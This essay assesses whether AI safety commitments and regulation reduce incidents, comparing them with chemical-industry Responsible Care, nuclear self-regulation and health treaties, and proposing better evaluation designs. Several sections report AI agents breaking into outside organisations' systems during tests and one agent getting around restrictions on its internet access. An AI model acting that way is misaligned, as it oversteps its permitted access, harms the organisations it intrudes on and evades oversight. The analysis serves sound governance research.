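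xAI provides some evidence that signing matters. It released its model Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, and agreed to the code's safety chapter at the end of that month. About three weeks later it published the missing card and the final version of its framework. But xAI had also received a good deal of public criticism for the missing card, and that could explain the same timing.

Other evidence suggests little difference. The Future of Life Institute's experts criticised four developers for weakening or dropping promises to pause. Three of them signed the code, but Meta did not. Competition seems to have affected all four similarly. A fair test of the code would need more time, since the Commission could not fine anyone under these rules until August 2026.

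### The agents that reached outside systems in 2026

No initiative stopped OpenAI's and Anthropic's models from breaking into other organisations' systems during tests in 2026, though we cannot know how many similar incidents these initiatives prevented. The episodes are more useful for seeing who can act when something goes wrong than for judging how well initiatives prevent incidents.

In the best-known case, the victim noticed the attack before the developer did. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI had the most information about the agents, but it did not conclude that they were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

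Anthropic disclosed its own cases on 30 July. Its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests that went back to April, so an outsider could have waited more than three months to find out. According to PYMNTS, some of the organisations that the two companies' models targeted never noticed. Those organisations had to rely on the developer's voluntary disclosure to learn what had happened.

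Australian officials also learned late that one of OpenAI's agents had got into the Medicare statistics portal. The delay may have done little damage, because the agent apparently reached no sensitive personal data. It would have mattered much more if the agent had copied patients' records or passwords, because a portal's operators cannot change stolen passwords or preserve evidence until they know about the breach. The officials could examine their own portal, but OpenAI held the records of what the agent had been trying to do.

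Some public authorities used their power to demand answers. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests six or seven weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, and California's attorney general issued a subpoena and later sued. The UN's scientific panel had no such power. The White House Accord did not yet exist, and it would have added little because, as PYMNTS noted, it does not require companies to publish their audit results. A company whose auditor found the fault could therefore have kept it secret.

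The companies decided what to pause, and no government is publicly known to have ordered any of the pauses. OpenAI said in August that it had stopped part of its training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until the 28th. Anthropic halted cybersecurity evaluations with outside partners and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, after another agent got around restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models.

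The timing makes it impossible to tell whether the pauses came from industry control or state pressure, because the Commission's enforcement powers began in the middle of these events. The companies stopped work faster than any authority could have made them, but a company that stops because regulators are watching is partly responding to the state. A simple comparison of July with September would credit the AI Act with pauses that OpenAI might have made anyway, since the incident itself is their most obvious cause.

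We also cannot conclude that OpenAI and Anthropic are more dangerous than their rivals. They run very large numbers of agents, and they told the public about incidents that others might have missed or concealed. As in the invented example, they may look worst in the record because they report the most.

### What happened to chemical companies that promised to do better

Because AI offers so few cases, industries with more companies and longer records are useful evidence. American chemical companies started a programme called Responsible Care in 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The industry's trade association required every member to adopt it and follow more than 100 management practices on matters such as pollution and plant safety, but each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress. One of the association's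 board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the requirements.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox examined 3,606 chemical facilities from 1987 to 1996. American factories have to report their releases of certain toxic chemicals to the government each year. King and Lenox weighted these releases by toxicity and compared each facility's releases with the amount expected for its size and branch of the industry.

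They found that the companies that joined polluted more than similar companies, and that members improved no faster than non-members. Members improved more slowly in one model, while membership had no significant effect in another, which in effect compares each company with itself over time. Meanwhile, the whole industry's toxic releases fell by almost half, so a comparison of only members' releases before and after 1989 would have made the programme look very successful.

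Part of the acceleration after 1990 came from companies outside the programme. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn public attention to non-members and so affected them more than its own members. If an AI developer that refused a pledge similarly copies the signers' safeguards, comparing the two groups will underestimate the pledge's effect. King and Lenox also admit that members may have looked dirtier because they reported their releases more carefully, which is the problem in the invented example.

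Later researchers tried to account better for the fact that companies choose whether to join. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They needed a factor that affects whether a company joins but does not directly affect pollution at the plant studied. An earlier version of the paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, explains one solution. Suppose officials in New Jersey press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant there. Joining Responsible Care now costs Dow less, because it has to do some of the work anyway, and if Dow joins, its Louisiana plant becomes a member too. The pressure in New Jersey gives Dow no direct reason to change anything in Louisiana, so if pollution there changes, the programme is the likely cause.

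With this method, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme, equal to about four years of the average decline across the plants they studied. The exact figure is somewhat uncertain because the earlier version, which used fewer plants and measured pollution relative to the number of employees, found no change on average and increases of 7 to 9 per cent in only some of its calculations. But neither version found that the programme reduced pollution, nor did King and Lenox.

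By contrast, a companion paper, *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3 per cent. It counted accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital, which a company cannot easily hide.

Members had more accidents than non-members in the raw figures, with 1.59 a year per 100 plants compared with 1.12, according to the researchers' slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* The programme appears to reduce accidents only when the members' rate is compared with the 4.31 that the researchers' model estimates they would have had without it. That is a large correction, and the main results were significant only at the 10 per cent level. A different method, which pairs members with similar non-members,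 put the reduction at 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, less than a quarter as much. I would not rely on the 69 per cent figure, though both methods suggest that accidents fell.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran suggest that the same programme reduced accidents but not pollution because the costs and benefits differ. Managers can prevent many accidents by paying attention, workers want to stay alive, and companies with safer plants pay less for insurance and lawsuits. Cutting pollution often means rebuilding equipment, and a company may gain nothing from reducing releases that no law limits.

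AI developers face a similar mixture. An agent that breaks out of a test embarrasses its developer and can lead to a lawsuit, and better isolation costs fairly little, so industry-led initiatives may work quite well there. Delaying a profitable model because it might help a stranger make a weapon is more like cutting unregulated pollution. This is a guess based on another industry, but it suggests that industry control may work for some duties and fail for others within the same initiative, so asking whether it works in general may be the wrong question.

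The comparison is limited because the chemical researchers could study over a thousand companies and use a compulsory public record of releases, and nothing similar exists for AI. But Responsible Care resembles the Frontier Model Forum in the features that seem to have mattered most, since neither had an outside check or a real penalty.

### Does an outside auditor help?

The chemical association later required members to get third-party certification, much as the White House Accord requires outside auditors. *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, an article by Andrew King published by the Tuck School of Business, lists impartial checks among the features of successful programmes, along with pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation.

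*The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (2018) covered 1,136 facilities between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no statistically significant effect on accidents. Because accidents are rare, the study could have missed a real but modest effect. The result also isn't evidence about pollution, where members had more room to improve. Still, we shouldn't assume that the accord's auditors will reduce incidents just because they come from outside.

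Membership of a voluntary programme can also change how the state treats a company. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that participants in Responsible Care had fewer planned government inspections than non-participants, and possibly more lenient ones. This frees inspectors to spend their time elsewhere if members deserve the trust, but weakens enforcement if they don't. Signatories of the EU code can likewise expect fewer questions from the AI Office, so researchers who count the breaches officials discover will have to allow for signatories being checked less closely.

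A programme may succeed at something other than safety. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that after the chemical industry set up its self-regulatory body, one company's accident did less harm to the other companies. This benefits the companies, but it doesn't show whether there were fewer accidents, which is what people living near the plants need.

### Self-regulation with inspectors nearby

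*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examines what makes companies carry out their own promises. It covers American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had committed to finding and correcting their own violations. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to do so if they had committed without an explicit threat of punishment, so a promise that a company makes only to escape a penalty may not last.

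Facilities with poor records were less likely to keep their commitments. In related work, Toffel and Short found in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* that facilities that committed to policing themselves had fewer abnormal events releasing toxic pollution. They found strong evidence of this for facilities with clean records but none for those with more problematic ones.

Given this pattern, we should be cautious about generalising from the most cooperative AI developers. If Anthropic improves its safeguards after making a voluntary promise, we can't assume that a less careful company would do the same. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation cannot replace ordinary enforcement, and this seems to apply well to AI. Their point about inspection is harder to apply because AI companies have rarely been inspected. Clean Air Act inspectors could visit a factory uninvited, but most government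 testers of AI models still need an invitation.

American nuclear operators are the usual example of self-regulation that worked. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants and press the weaker ones to improve. In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees drew on well over one hundred interviews and described a dramatic improvement in how the industry ran its plants. The title refers to the operators' belief that one more serious accident could ruin all of them.

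Rees had no comparison group because every operator belonged to the institute, and the government regulator was also changing. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that almost all the companies in a concentrated industry typically join a programme at about the same time, which makes its effect difficult to identify. AI researchers will have the same problem with the White House Accord, because all five leading American developers joined on the same day.

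King and Lenox discuss why nuclear operators may have done better than chemical companies. There were fewer nuclear operators, and regulation limited competition between them. The institute also had the Nuclear Regulatory Commission behind it, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Twice, the institute gave the commission its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

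Like nuclear operators, AI developers are few. But they compete fiercely, whereas an electricity company had no reason to fear losing customers to a rival while it repaired a reactor. It's also unclear whether AI companies believe that one company's disaster would hurt them all. Until they do, and until some authority is ready to act on what an industry body reports, the nuclear case supports shared control better than it supports leaving safety to industry.

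### Whether treaties change what they set out to change

The best evidence on international agreements is a 2022 review by Steven Hoffman and his co-authors, which covered 224 studies. *Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access* summarises the review as finding that treaties often fell short of their aims, except in trade and finance, and that enforcement mechanisms were the main feature negotiators could adjust to make treaties work better.

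On this evidence, the Council of Europe's convention on AI looks unpromising, since it has no penalties for states that ignore it. A treaty that gave states market access only if they supervised AI developers would be more like a trade agreement, and perhaps more effective. But none of the treaties in the review dealt with frontier AI. Trade agreements may also do well partly because governments sign them when they already want to trade, so adding a trade penalty to a safety treaty might not make it as effective.

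Hoffman also worked on a test of a single treaty, the World Health Organization's tobacco convention. *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* compared trends in cigarette consumption before and after the treaty, a method known as interrupted time series analysis. It found no evidence that the treaty had sped up the worldwide decline, although the measures it recommends do reduce smoking where governments carry them out. An AI treaty could have the same problem if governments sign it but don't adopt good rules. The method is hard to use for AI because it needs a long and stable record. Cigarettes changed little over several decades, whereas an AI agent of 2026 can do things that no model could do in 2023.

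A simpler approach is to ask the people involved. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice on the international recruitment* did this for a voluntary code meant to stop rich countries from recruiting too many doctors and nurses from poorer ones. Researchers interviewed informants in four high-income countries 11 months after governments adopted the code and again after four years. Both times, most said it had led to no significant change in policy or regulation. Researchers could ask engineers at AI companies the same question. An engineer might know that a company changed a test environment because of SB 53, even if no public document mentions the change. Engineers can't tell us whether the change prevented harm, but their answers would help separate the effects of initiatives that started in the same month.

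### What a better test would look like

A feasible test would begin with one definition of an incident for all developers. California, New York and the EU have different definitions and deadlines, so the same escape could count in one place and not another. The definition should include near misses, such as an agent that tries to reach an outside server and fails. Near misses are far more common than disasters, so researchers would not have to wait 23 years for a result. They would have to check that near misses and serious incidents rise and fall together, because a developer could reduce the harmless ones and leave the dangerous ones.

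Developers should also report how many hours their agents ran. If a company triples its hours of testing and its incidents double, each hour of testing has become safer even though the number of incidents has risen.

The next task is to estimate how many incidents go unreported. Ecologists estimate fish populations by catching some fish, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. A similar method can be used to estimate the number of incidents. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that developers report 30 incidents, outside organisations report 20, and 12 appear on both lists. Developers therefore reported 12 of the 20 incidents that outsiders knew about, or 60 per cent. If they report the same share of all incidents, there were about 30 / 0.6 = 50. That is probably too low, because incidents that victims notice are also easier for developers to notice, and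 some victims notice nothing. Testers could check the estimate by staging a few escapes without telling the safety team and counting how many the team reports.

Regulators should stagger start dates. Say the AI Office wants to place inspectors at nine developers but has enough staff to start at only three at a time. It could draw lots and start with three companies in January, three in May and three in September. Until September, some companies would have no inspectors and could be compared with those that did, and neither careful nor troubled companies could choose to go first. Drawing lots is hardly unfair, since some companies have to wait anyway.

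There are 1,680 ways to divide nine companies into three waves of three. Researchers can calculate the apparent effect for each and see where the effect for the actual order ranks. If it is among the 84 largest, chance alone would produce such a result no more than 5 per cent of the time. Nine companies is still a small sample, but this method measures the uncertainty that creates.

The same design could test the type of control directly. All nine developers would accept the same duty, for example to isolate their test environments. Some, chosen by lot, would be checked by a government inspector for the first year and the rest by an auditor of their own choosing, and then the two groups would swap. Any difference would then come from who does the checking, not from the content of the rule. Assigning inspectors to separate projects inside each company would give a bigger sample, but it would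 probably fail because a repair to shared software would protect every project, including those in the comparison group.

Finally, researchers should publish what they will measure before they see any results. *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, a plan for a review of treaties, lists the comparisons to be made, such as between treaties with different means of enforcement and between studies of different design. AI researchers could name one main outcome, such as unauthorised contacts with outside systems per million agent-hours, and commit to publishing the result whatever it is. Otherwise a ministry could count reports, a company could count pauses and a campaign group could cite the worst incident, each choosing the measure that gave the result it wanted.

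The main obstacle is political, because an experiment that included the Chinese developers and work inside American laboratories would need consent that nobody has given. The AI Office can demand information from developers that sell models in Europe, and a smaller trial with the four leading developers that signed the EU code might be possible. But there are only six ways to split four companies into a treatment group and a control group of two each, so even a perfect result would occur by chance one time in six. Such a trial would be useful mainly for testing whether the reporting works.
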